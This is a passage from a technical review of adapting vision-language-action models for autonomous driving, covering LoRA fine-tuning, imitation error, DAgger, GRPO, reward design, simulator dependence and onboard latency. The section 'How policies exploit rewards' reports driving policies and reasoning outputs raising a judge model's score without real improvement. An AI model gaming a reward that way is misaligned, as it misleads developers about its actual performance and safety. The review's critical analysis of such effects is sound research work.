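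If a policy has a separate output network, that network needs training along with the adapters. *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to steer a mobile robot, training 12.6 million adapter parameters and 4.9 million parameters in the network that produces the trajectory.

### Merging, swapping and quantising

After training, developers can compute *W*′ once and store it in place of *W*. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, which is useful in a car, where the model must respond quickly. An unmerged adapter adds two small matrix multiplications for each matrix it adapts.

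Keeping the adapter separate would let a vehicle store one base model and load different adapters for, say, left-hand and right-hand traffic. The adapter in the example takes up about 4 MB, compared with nearly 1 GB for the model. However, each adapter produces a different policy, so little can be inferred about one from test results for another.

Quantised variants save more memory by storing the frozen weights with fewer bits. The best known, QLoRA, uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16 and trains the adapter at higher precision. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model then take about 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB. Merging becomes harder, because producing a 4-bit model means rounding the merged weights again. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart and the adapter changes a weight by 0.004, rounding will usually restore the old value and erase that part of the training. Developers therefore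 need to test the exact version that will run in the car.

Other variants change the form of the update. DoRA, for example, trains the length and the direction of the weight vectors separately. *The System Description of CPS Team for Track on Driving with Language* (2025) found plain LoRA slightly better than DoRA and faster to train, but it tested the models on questions about driving scenes, not on driving.

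### Two driving models with adapters

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy built from Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter VLM. Its adapters have rank 16 and α = 32 and are applied to the same four attention matrices as in the example above. The training data were about 20,000 CARLA images from a rule-based driver, and fine-tuning fitted on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The model receives a camera image, the car's state in words and a route instruction. It outputs a throttle value, a steering value and a written explanation, but no separate brake value. The loss is the squared error of the two control values plus the token loss of the explanation.

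Dagda and colleagues then checked the policy's actions on about 3,600 other images against three rules from the British Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. The fine-tuned policy passed 92.9% of the checks. But on icy roads it kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of cases, and it never slowed down when it had to give way to a pedestrian. Those situations must have been a small share of the checks for the overall pass rate to be so high. Later reward-based training raised that rate to 97.6%.

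Dagda and colleagues attribute the failures to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules. That is plausible, since they describe an expert that reacts to red lights and obstacles ahead, but do not mention it reacting to people waiting to cross. But the policy also imitated this expert badly. Its throttle was off by 47% on average, and the root-mean-square error was barely larger, at 48%, which means it was wrong by a similar amount in almost every image. One possible reason is that the loss adds up the errors of every token in the explanation, which could easily outweigh the errors in the two control values. So the experiment does not cleanly separate the limits of imitation from the limits of this training run.

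The Chalmers thesis tested its lorry in closed loop. Zhao and Wang counted a run as a success if the lorry reached the end of the road without a collision, without leaving the road and within the time limit:

| Model | 3 other vehicles, before → after | 7 other vehicles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88% → 100% | 66% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 97% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
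| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 2% → 66% | 48% → 42% |

The thesis concludes that fine-tuning improved the success rate of all the models, but the DeepSeek model did slightly worse in dense traffic. A difference of 6 points could be due to chance unless there were several hundred runs. Some of the Llama model's improvement came from making fewer invalid decisions. Before fine-tuning, 9% of its decisions in light traffic were invalid because its reasons exceeded the length limit, and afterwards none were.

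A conventional controller kept the lorry's distance from the vehicle ahead in every run, so a policy that always stayed in its lane would probably have finished most of them too. A 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the models made good decisions. Zhao and Wang say that the models never fully learned when to change lanes and were clumsy in some situations.

### How high the rank has to be

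None of these driving studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Dagda et al., Zhang et al., and Zhao and Wang used adapters, while Xu et al. trained all of DriveGPT4-V2 except its vision encoder. The best available evidence on how the two methods compare comes from related models.

In *DA-WAM*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared freezing, LoRA and full fine-tuning in a driving planner that has no language model and uses a pretrained video encoder to judge candidate trajectories. On NAVSIM, the planner scored 91.95 out of 100 with the encoder frozen, 92.98 with LoRA and 92.62 with full fine-tuning. In a separate test of LoRA's rank, it scored 93.10 at rank 8, 93.21 at 16, 93.46 at 32 and 93.08 at 64. Adapting the encoder clearly helped, but the differences between ranks are so small that they could be due to chance.

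Robot arms offer a closer parallel to driving VLAs because their policies also contain a language model. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the robot model π0 to four assembly tasks on a real arm, such as inserting a bolt. They measured the average share of each task that the arm completed. Full fine-tuning reached 0.76, LoRA with a rank of 32 reached 0.74, and higher ranks did no better. LoRA cut the memory needed for the weights and optimiser from 36.2 to 10.8 GiB. Each version had only 80 trials, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so the trials could have missed a real disadvantage of several percentage points for LoRA.

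Ferchau and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning were far from low-rank. In the language model's feed-forward layers, the best rank-32 approximation of these changes would capture only about 37% of their sum of squares. Since the rank-32 adapter performed about as well as full fine-tuning, much of what full fine-tuning changes seems to be irrelevant to the task.

The LoRA versions achieved this result with the vision encoder trained in full. Task progress fell to 0.43 with an adapter on the encoder instead, and to 0.14 with the encoder frozen. The camera views in a factory may be too different from the pretraining images. Driving may not need full encoder training, since DriveGPT4-V2 performed well in CARLA with a frozen vision encoder.

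Where the adapter goes can matter more than its size. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), at the car maker Li Auto, compared placements on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 97.5% of trials. Adapters on the action expert alone reached only 78.6%, even with a rank of 512 and 104 million trained parameters, while adapters on the VLM alone reached 96.2% with 47 million. Learning to act apparently required changes in how the model represents the scene and the instruction, and training the action expert alone could not make up for the lack of those changes.

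Another limitation of LoRA is that an ordinary adapter applies the same update throughout a movement, although reaching for an object and gripping it need different control. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) uses an adapter that changes with the phase of the movement. On LIBERO, it succeeded 30.6 percentage points more often than standard LoRA and 12.2 points more often than a higher-rank adapter with as many parameters. Motorway cruising and parking might also need different control, but nobody seems to have tried such an adapter in a driving model.

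Low-rank adapters are also less attractive when the model is small. *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025) adapted an 11.5-million-parameter network that predicts future laser scans and does not drive. Full fine-tuning scored 27.76 and 16.67 on the paper's two accuracy measures, while a rank-32 adapter scored 26.27 and 13.16. A rank-128 adapter would have required training 10.2 million parameters, nearly as many as in the whole model.

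A rank of 16 to 32 often seems to be enough when the pretrained model already handles similar images and the adapter covers the language model. Some developers use LoRA only for experiments. *PhysWAM* (2026), which describes a driving planner that also predicts how the scene will develop, compares design options with rank-128 adapters and then fully fine-tunes the final model.

### Why imitation errors compound

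Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning solves covariate shift, because both minimise the average error on situations the expert driver reached. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how much worse a policy trained this way can do once it controls the car.

Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, and each bad moment, such as one spent outside the lane, costs at most 1. In situations the expert would reach, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε. Until its first mistake, it is in exactly the situations the expert would be in, so the probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that it may be somewhere the training data never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake at step *t* can therefore cost up to *T* − *t* + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1),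 which is no more than ε*T*². If *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, then

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + ε*T*²

At 10 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 decisions. Let ε be 1 in 10,000. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.06 bad moments over the drive, while the bound allows up to 36. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the average with immediate recovery and quadruples the bound.

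The bound describes the worst case and does not predict how a particular car will behave. Many small driving mistakes are easy to correct, and a controller that pulls the car back to the lane centre prevents some of the drift. But the bound shows that lowering ε has limited benefit, since the penalty grows with the square of the drive's length.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the trajectory planned at the previous moment to the model's input. The open-loop score dropped from 60 to 6 out of 100, and the closed-loop score, with traffic that did not react, dropped from 38 to 25. They concluded that the model had learned to copy the old plan and neglect the traffic, since consecutive plans are nearly identical. Copying works while the old plan is good, but when the plan is the model's own, any errors in it carry over into the next.

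Their final model, trained on more data and without this input, scored 85 in the open-loop test and 70 and 67 in the two closed-loop tests. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner without a language model, scored 46 in the open-loop test but 90 and 92 in closed loop. Covariate shift is one likely reason, though the tests also use different criteria. The open-loop score depends on similarity to the human driver, which PDM-Closed does not aim for.

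### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to collect data on-policy, in the situations the policy itself reaches. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method for this in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy drives, an expert labels each situation with the correct action, and developers add these examples to the training set and retrain the policy. The error rate ε is then measured in the situations the policy reaches. If one mistake adds at most *u* to the cost of the rest of the drive, the extra cost is roughly *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to the drive's length, *T*. This advantage disappears where a single mistake causes a crash, because *u* is then large.

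Xu and colleagues used a version of this for DriveGPT4-V2, with the better-informed second language model as the expert. Both models computed an action at each moment. When their actions differed by more than a threshold, the expert took control and the software saved the expert's action as a new training example. This added about 150,000 examples to the original 300,000. After retraining, the driving score rose from 63 to 70 out of 100. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer collisions and violations, since the share of the route completed rose only from 90% to 91%.

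The retrained policy also had 50% more data, and the experiment did not include a policy given the same amount of extra ordinary autopilot data. More ordinary data might also have helped. In the same tests, Transfuser++, a planner without a language model, improved from 58 to 65 when trained on three times as much. On-policy examples probably help more per sample because they show recoveries, but this experiment does not measure how much more.

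Collecting on-policy data on a real road requires letting an unfinished policy drive. A safety driver can act as the expert by taking over, and each takeover supplies a label. But the driver will intervene before the situation becomes dangerous, so data on the most serious situations still has to come from simulation.

### What fine-tuning can erase

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures only how well the model matches the driving examples, so training can degrade the model's other abilities. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting. It can also happen with LoRA, even though the original weights stay frozen, because the model computes with *W*′ while the adapter is in place. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

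Zhao and Wang tested their models' general abilities with MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). Almost all of the models did worse after learning to drive the lorry. The largest relative drop was about 16%, for Llama 3.1 on HellaSwag with a rank of 128 and α = 256. As the rank and α increased, scores tended to rise and then fall, although higher ranks always fitted the driving examples better. With only 5,000 examples, a large adapter probably has spare capacity to memorise them.

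Fine-tuning on a narrow task can remove a model's ability to explain its answers. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) trained video models to tell whether a car was moving forwards or backwards, or speeding up or slowing down. With 400 clips for each pair and adapters of rank 16, nearly all the models became almost perfect at a task they had failed when only prompted. But they stopped producing open-ended reasoning and gave only one of two answers.

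Such losses can stay hidden in ordinary tests. Xia and colleagues pretrained one robot policy with its VLM frozen and another with all weights trainable, then fine-tuned both on the standard LIBERO tasks. Their success rates on those tasks were almost equal, at 97.2% and 97.5%. When the testers changed conditions such as the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the camera noise, the policy with the frozen VLM succeeded in 74.9% of trials and the other in 68.8%. With sensor noise alone, the rates were 82% and 57%. However, the fully trained policy did better when objects were in new places.

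Training on text alongside actions can limit the damage. When Xia and colleagues had the fully trained model also describe each movement in words during pretraining, its success rate under changed conditions rose from 68.8% to 72.3%. The rate fell to 65.8% when they shuffled the descriptions to no longer match the movements, so training on text was evidently not enough by itself.

For driving, the knowledge most worth preserving is about rare situations, such as a truck about to lose its cargo. Ordinary driving data contain few such cases, so fine-tuning on them would not correct the model if it lost this knowledge. MMLU and HellaSwag would not reveal the loss either. A more useful check would be to give the model the same unusual traffic scenes before and after fine-tuning and compare the actions it chooses.

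## Reinforcement learning in simulated traffic

An imitation-trained policy learns only from situations an expert reached, and its loss does not account for whether the car later crashes. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's action as the training target with a reward, a number for how well a drive went. The policy tries several actions in the same scene, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. DAgger also lets the policy act, but it needs an expert to supply the right action in every situation, whereas reinforcement learning only needs software that can detect a good or bad result, such as a collision.

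Developers use reinforcement learning after imitation because a policy that began with random actions would crash too often to learn much. Yang and colleagues write the usual objective as minimising −E[R(τ)] + λΩ(θ). R(τ) is the reward for a sampled drive τ, E is the average over the drives the policy produces, and Ω is a penalty that grows as changes to the parameters θ move the policy away from the one learned by imitation. A larger λ preserves more of the imitated behaviour.

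### Group relative policy optimisation

Many driving VLAs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for language models that solve mathematical problems. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same scene. If attempt *i* earns the reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

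*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a parked van blocks half of the lane and the policy samples four trajectories. Their rewards below, invented for this example, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.324.

| Trajectory | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes the van with a wide gap | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.23 |
| B: stops and waits behind the van | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
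| C: passes the van, then brakes hard | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.31 |
| D: hits the van's mirror | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.54 |

Training makes A much more likely, C slightly more likely and D much less likely. It neither encourages nor discourages B. But if D had followed A's path and also scored 0.9, B's advantage would have been −1.26, and training would have made the same safe stop less likely.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, give the full loss as

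L = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/|*y*ᵢ|) Σⱼ min(ρᵢⱼ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)*A*ᵢ) + β KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, |*y*ᵢ| is the length of attempt *i* in tokens, and ρᵢⱼ is the current probability of its *j*-th token divided by the probability when the policy sampled it. All tokens in an attempt share its advantage. The clip function limits how far one group can move the policy. If both ε values are 0.2 and a token's probability started at 20%, raising it above 24% brings no further benefit for a token in A, and lowering it below 16% brings none for a token in D.

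The last term penalises the new policy for differing from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two give the same probabilities. If the starting model waited behind the van half of the time and the new policy waits 10% of the time, KL is 0.37. If the new policy gives half of its probability to something the starting model did once in a thousand attempts, KL is about 2.8. So the penalty mostly discourages behaviour the starting model almost never showed.

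*AXE* (2026) describes a planner with 48.3 million parameters and apparently no language model. Its developers freeze the planner and use PPO, with a similar penalty and β = 0.02, to train a LoRA adapter with 0.54 million parameters. The adapter is convenient because switching it off restores the starting model for the comparison.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in score. If three attempts score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than A got for passing the van safely. Some developers therefore leave out the division or skip groups with little variation. Yan and colleagues consider the division vital for their model, because plans may differ by 0.1 m in one scene and 10 m in another.

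If all attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues say this is especially common in driving, because imitation-trained policies stay close to the demonstrations and attempts at routine scenes score close to the maximum. GRPO also cannot reinforce a manoeuvre that the policy never samples.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) shows how developers vary the trajectories that a diffusion-like network generates. The language model writes eight explanations for each scene, and the network produces one trajectory per explanation, with random noise added in the last three of its ten steps. The developers use smooth noise that bends or shifts the whole path, by roughly 1.7 m along the road and 0.26 m sideways per step, because separate noise on every waypoint would mostly make the path jittery.

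### Recorded scenes and responsive simulators

Reinforcement learning can be open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop training, software scores plans that the policy makes from recorded moments, and those plans don't affect what the policy sees next. In closed-loop training, the policy must continue from wherever its last plan left the car.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* used open-loop training on about 30,000 recorded scenes, with rewards that included the NAVSIM score. The rate at which the model left the road in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, fell from 24% to 12%. Training on recordings can therefore improve closed-loop driving.

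Some open-loop rewards are another form of imitation. Yan and colleagues deduct 0.2 points for each metre of average distance from the human's path, down to a minimum of −1. In *Driving with Advice*, Wang, Yu and colleagues first train a language model to choose a direction and a speed change. They give a reward of 1 only if both match the expert's, so a safe stop earns nothing if the expert only slowed down. They then train a diffusion planner with rewards for following the model's advice, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly.

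Cost is the main reason for using recordings. Yan and colleagues point out that CARLA's images look different from real ones, and that neural reconstruction simulators, which build scenes from recorded sensor data and render them from new viewpoints, can be expensive and still inaccurate. They compromise with "semi-closed-loop" training. The model writes notes about nearby road users and receives its own earlier notes as input, while the images and the car's past positions come from the recording.

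NVIDIA (2026) launched AlpaGym, a framework for closed-loop training, on 1 June. The documentation for NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* describes the process:

1. AlpaSim sends the policy camera images, the car's motion and the route.
2. The policy returns a trajectory, AlpaSim moves the car, and the exchange repeats until the drive ends.
3. Software scores the finished drive.
4. The trainer makes a GRPO update and sends the new weights to the computers running the next drives.

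The scenes come from real recordings and take up about 1.5 GB each, or 1.5 TB in total. Even a small trial run with the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 needs at least two graphics cards.

In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reported that AlpaGym training improved the closed-loop driving performance of Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model for use in vehicles, by 48.9% over the best version without closed-loop reinforcement learning. According to NVIDIA figures in a Chinese press report, 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, the trained model drove 875 AlpaSim scenes three times each and averaged 15.15 km between events in which it left the road or caused a collision. If the 48.9% refers to this distance, the comparison version averaged about 10.2 km.

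NVIDIA built the model, the training framework and the simulator, and also made the measurements. The gain is large enough that the model probably did improve in AlpaSim, but it does not show how much of that improvement would remain in another simulator or on a road.

### What rewards contain

A driving reward usually combines several terms. NVIDIA suggests this simple one as a starting point for AlpaGym:

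R = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded drive

Developers can add reward terms for comfort, such as a penalty for sudden changes in acceleration, and for traffic rules, such as the Highway Code checks that Dagda and colleagues used. Such rules take little computation and are easy to understand, but they barely measure whether a lane change looks natural or the car yields at the right moment. Some developers therefore train a model on human preferences and use its scores as part of the reward.

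Rewards can also cover the written reasoning. NVIDIA penalised Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model, when its explanation did not match its action. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA scored the reasoning with a separate model, AlpaJudge, which it calibrated against human ratings. According to 雷峰网, 60% of the score in one version of AlpaJudge depends on whether the explanation matches the car's action and whether that action is safe. The other 40% depends on whether the explanation fits the images, includes the important factors and connects cause and effect. This version also receives the car's later manoeuvres as input, so it can only work offline.

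The weights matter as much as the terms, and developers usually tune them by hand. Suppose progress in NVIDIA's example runs from 0 for standing still to 1 for completing the route. Before the other terms are counted, a policy that always completes the route but collides in 12% of drives averages 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for standing still. The distance term penalizes standing still, since a stationary car falls steadily further behind the recorded one, but its weight is small.

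The same weights can also reward reckless driving. Once collisions are rare, a policy that gains 0.2 in progress but causes one more collision per hundred drives scores 0.1 higher overall. NVIDIA recommends adding terms for the failures seen in the simulated drives, but this helps only with failures that somebody notices.

### How policies exploit rewards

A policy exploits a reward when it raises its score without driving better in the way the developers intended. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score can rise because the policy improves on one easy component, and recommend reporting each component separately.

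In an NVIDIA experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super, training with a baseline reward raised a judge model's score for the reasoning by 13.4%, but human ratings of the same reasoning rose only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge as the reward, the judge model's score rose 10.2% and human ratings rose 11.4%, 雷峰网 reports. The baseline evidently rewarded features that raised the judge model's score but that people did not value. Both measures rate the model's explanations, which can improve without the driving improving.

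Clear cases of driving policies that learned to stand still are harder to find. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on turns in three photorealistic simulators. Alpamayo 1.5 stalled in 16% of the scored turns in AlpaSim and 30% in HUGSIM, but only 1% in Odyssey. The tests do not establish the cause, which could be excessive avoidance of collisions, unfamiliar images or a badly placed route.

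### Language models that only give rewards

A language model can also supply the reward while a different network learns to drive. The car then doesn't have to run a language model, which avoids slow answers and hallucinations on the road.

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in highway-env, the simulator used for DiLu. The driving policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It received four numbers (the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes) and chose one of five meta-actions. After each action, Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B received the speed and the time to collision in the current lane, before and after the action, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The language model was prompted to put avoiding collisions first but to favour a speed of about 30 m/s when safe.

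Anvar and colleagues added this score to the simulator's own reward, which favoured speed and penalised collisions. They compared training on the combined reward with training on the simulator's reward alone, and with language models that chose the actions directly. Training lasted 50,000 steps. In the table, success means finishing a drive without a collision and is measured over 100 test drives. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 m/s or less, and 1 means 30 m/s or more.

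| Policy | Highway: success, speed | Merge: success, speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator reward only | 89%, 0.68 | 73%, 0.74 |
| Qwen chooses actions | 87%, 0.23 | 31%, 0.56 |
| Gemma chooses actions | 91%, 0.07 | 75%, 0.14 |
| Qwen reward, dense | 91%, 0.32 | 90%, 0.30 |
| Qwen reward, averaged | 57%, 0.78 | 54%, 0.79 |
| Qwen reward, centred | 80%, 0.70 | 74%, 0.73 |
| Gemma reward, dense | 95%, 0.23 | 91%, 0.39 |
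| Gemma reward, averaged | 99%, 0.26 | 98%, 0.34 |
| Gemma reward, centred | 97%, 0.22 | 97%, 0.37 |

Policies trained on Gemma's rewards consistently collided less and drove more slowly. They averaged 22 to 23 m/s on the highway, compared with about 27 m/s for the policy without a language model. Anvar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent safety comes from the simulator, because the other cars pull ahead of a slow ego vehicle and leave it few to hit. The language models that chose actions directly also benefited from this, and they almost never changed lanes. The slow policies trained on Gemma's rewards are probably the closest of these cases to reward exploitation, though Gemma's own bias toward caution may also explain them.

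The paper's three ways of combining the rewards, "dense", "averaged" and "centred", are nearly the same and rank any two drives in the same order. Let *R* be the simulator's reward and *s* the language model's score, both between 0 and 1. Dense is *R* + *s*, and averaged is half of that. Centred subtracts 0.5 from *s*, adds *R* and rescales the sum from the range −0.5 to 1.5 to the range 0 to 1, which also gives (*R* + *s*)/2.

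Yet the success rate with Qwen's rewards on the highway was 91%, 57% or 80%. The gap between 57% and 80% is too large to be chance in 100 test drives. Unless the code differs from the description, the gap must come from variation between training runs, perhaps because Qwen's scores varied. The paper attributes such differences to the combination method and the models' attitudes to risk, but its Qwen results are too unstable to support that. These results also contradict its conclusion that language models always make driving more cautious, because the averaged version drove faster and crashed more than the policy without a language model.

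The scoring model also had no information about cars behind or beside the ego vehicle, so a lane change could earn a high reward for clearing the road ahead even if it cut off another driver. The finished policy, which received only four numbers, could not use a language model's general knowledge of rare situations.

### One simulator for training and testing

AlpaGym trains policies in AlpaSim, and NVIDIA's guide recommends testing them on other AlpaSim scenes. *AXE* uses 1,761 scenes for training and 441 for validation, all from the same simulator. New scenes can reveal that a policy has memorised particular roads, but they contain the same simulator errors as the training scenes. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, a policy can learn to take corners too fast and still pass every test.

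Gao and colleagues' results show that scores can depend heavily on the simulator. Five of their seven models had a "home" benchmark, which the developers had used for training or for reporting results. These models passed 64% of the turns on their home benchmarks and 36% on the other two. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% in AlpaSim, its home, but 42% in HUGSIM and 28% in Odyssey. AlpaSim's turns may be somewhat easier, since the recorded human drives passed all of them but only 88% and 89% in the other two simulators. That difference is too small to explain Alpamayo 1.5's gap. A home advantage can also arise without training on the benchmark, if developers choose the version of a model that scores best on it.

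Skills learned in one simulator can still carry over to others. Gao and colleagues trained a lane-keeping network without a language model on driving logs, then with DAgger in AlpaSim. Its pass rate rose from 19% to 76% in AlpaSim, from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points in each simulator, so closed-loop training in AlpaSim also helped in the other two. A comparable test for Alpamayo 2 Edge would compare its performance in Odyssey and HUGSIM before and after AlpaGym training.

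## Small models in experiments and in vehicles

Alpamayo 2 Edge has a backbone of about 2 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of Alpamayo 2 Super's. "Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Researchers use models of this size so that they can repeat experiments within their budget. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a group can train a 0.6-billion-parameter model 11 times with the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model once on the same data. Car developers use small models because they have a fixed onboard computer and a deadline for every answer. A model can be small enough to train repeatedly but still too slow to use in a car.

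### Small models in research

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SARAD*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to predict collisions in highway-env, the simulator DiLu also used. The ego vehicle shares a four-lane road with nine others and receives their exact positions and speeds. A small network without a language model learns to drive by reinforcement learning. During training, a larger language model, Qwen-Plus, suggests actions in place of the usual random exploration. Qwen3-0.6B receives the scene and a proposed action and predicts whether a collision will follow within 2 seconds. If the risk is too high, fixed rules such as emergency braking take over. Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on 40,000 simulated examples, half of them from the three frames before a collision.

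Late in training, the average drive lasted 23.3 with the reinforcement-learning network alone and 24.9 with the full system. When Wu and colleagues replaced Qwen3-0.6B with a conventional predictor built from decision trees and kept everything else the same, the average was 24.4. Drives therefore lasted about 2% longer with the small language model than with the decision trees. Over all of training, however, the decision-tree version earned slightly more total reward.

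A drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The full system's drives had an average length of 24.9. If that figure is in seconds, at least 38% of them must have ended in a collision, because with fewer collisions the average would be higher even if every crash happened immediately. The learning curves come from one training run per version, so the 2% could also be chance. A 0.6-billion-parameter model is small enough that each version could have been trained many times.

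At ETH Zurich, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, ran language models on the computer of a 1:10 scale car. They used Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both somewhat above the small range. One task was to check whether about 2 seconds of the car's motion complied with an instruction such as "Drive normally!" The other was to correct the car's behaviour by changing the settings of a model predictive controller, such as its speed limits and cost weights. GPT-4o generated the fine-tuning data, with 626 examples for the first task and 150 for the second.

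The table shows accuracy on the first task. The hints are short facts about the car, such as its normal speed range.

| Model | Instruction only | With hints | Hints and fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, then about 5 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 72.2% | 78.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.8% | 82.5% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 92.5% | – | – |

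A few hundred examples were enough for a clear improvement, probably because the task is narrow. Baumann and colleagues chose the eight test instructions so that a program could work out the correct answers. For "Reverse the car!", the program checks whether the speed is negative. A short program would therefore score 100% on this test. A language model is useful for instructions that nobody has programmed, but the test doesn't include any.

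On the second task, in simulation, the compressed Qwen2.5 followed four instructions 47% more closely on average than the controller's default settings. The default settings had no instruction to follow, so this measures instruction-following more than driving skill. For the physical car, the researchers showed individual examples. In one, the car had hit a wall, and the model correctly gave the command to reverse, although its explanation wrongly described the sideways speed as high.

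### What a delay costs on the road

During a delay of *t* seconds, a car at speed *v* travels *vt* metres before it can react. If it then brakes at a constant rate *b*, it needs another *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 8 m/s², the braking distance is 56 m, and the totals are as follows:

| Delay | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.5 m | 58 m |
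| 175 ms | 5 m | 62 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 116 m |
| 5.5 s | 165 m | 221 m |

Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view 80 m ahead. With a delay of 175 ms, the car stops 18 m short of it. With a delay of 2 seconds, the car starts to brake 20 m from the obstacle and hits it at 24 m/s.

The model's computing time is only part of the delay. If the software takes a new image only after processing the last one, an obstacle that appears just after an image is taken won't show up until the next. With a computing time of 175 ms, the delay can then reach 350 ms, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 10.5 m. The brakes also need time to build up pressure.

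The last row of the table is for the ETH car's computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, on which the compressed Qwen2.5 took 5.5 seconds per answer. Correcting the car's behaviour takes two answers, one for each task. That delay may be acceptable when a passenger asks for a smoother ride, but not for an emergency stop. Baumann and colleagues therefore leave steering and braking to the controller, which runs at its own fixed rate while the language model computes.

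### Distillation and quantisation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. In its classic form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not only from a single correct answer. If the teacher gives action *a* the probability *q*(*a*) and the student gives it π(*a*), the loss is

L = −Σ *q*(*a*) log π(*a*)

An update raises an action's score when π(*a*) is below *q*(*a*) and lowers it when π(*a*) is above *q*(*a*). In the earlier motorway merge example, the model gave "change left" 20.1% and "keep speed" 11.0%. If "slow down" is the only correct answer, training lowers both. If a teacher instead gives 70% to slowing down, 29% to keeping speed and 1% to changing left, training raises "keep speed" and lowers "change left", so the student learns that keeping speed is acceptable and changing left is dangerous.

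Many projects train the student only on the teacher's written answers, which is simpler and works with closed models. The student can pick up the teacher's habits along with its knowledge. Baumann and colleagues at ETH used GPT-4o's answers this way. They also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned long step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. After training on GPT-4o's shorter answers, it wrote more concisely, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.3%.

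Quantisation saves memory and also makes a model faster, because generating each token requires reading nearly all of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A Jetson Orin has a memory bandwidth of roughly 200 GB/s. At that speed and 8 bits per weight, a model with 2.45 billion parameters needs at least 12 ms per token, and one with 32 billion needs at least 160 ms. A 20-token explanation would take a quarter of a second with the small model and more than 3 seconds with the large one.

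Reducing Qwen2.5's weights from 16 to about 5 bits each and changing the inference software cut its answer time on the ETH car's computer from 30.5 to 5.5 seconds. The software probably accounts for part of the speedup. The model's seven billion weights would need 14 GB at 16 bits, but Baumann and colleagues list 6.9 GB for the 16-bit version, so some of its weights were apparently already compressed.

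Compression caused a negligible loss of accuracy on the first task, but an average can hide losses in specific cases. When told to reduce jerkiness, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 drove 23% more smoothly than the default settings before compression and slightly less smoothly afterwards. Baumann and colleagues warn that these closed-loop results are not deterministic, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

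### Alpamayo 2 Edge

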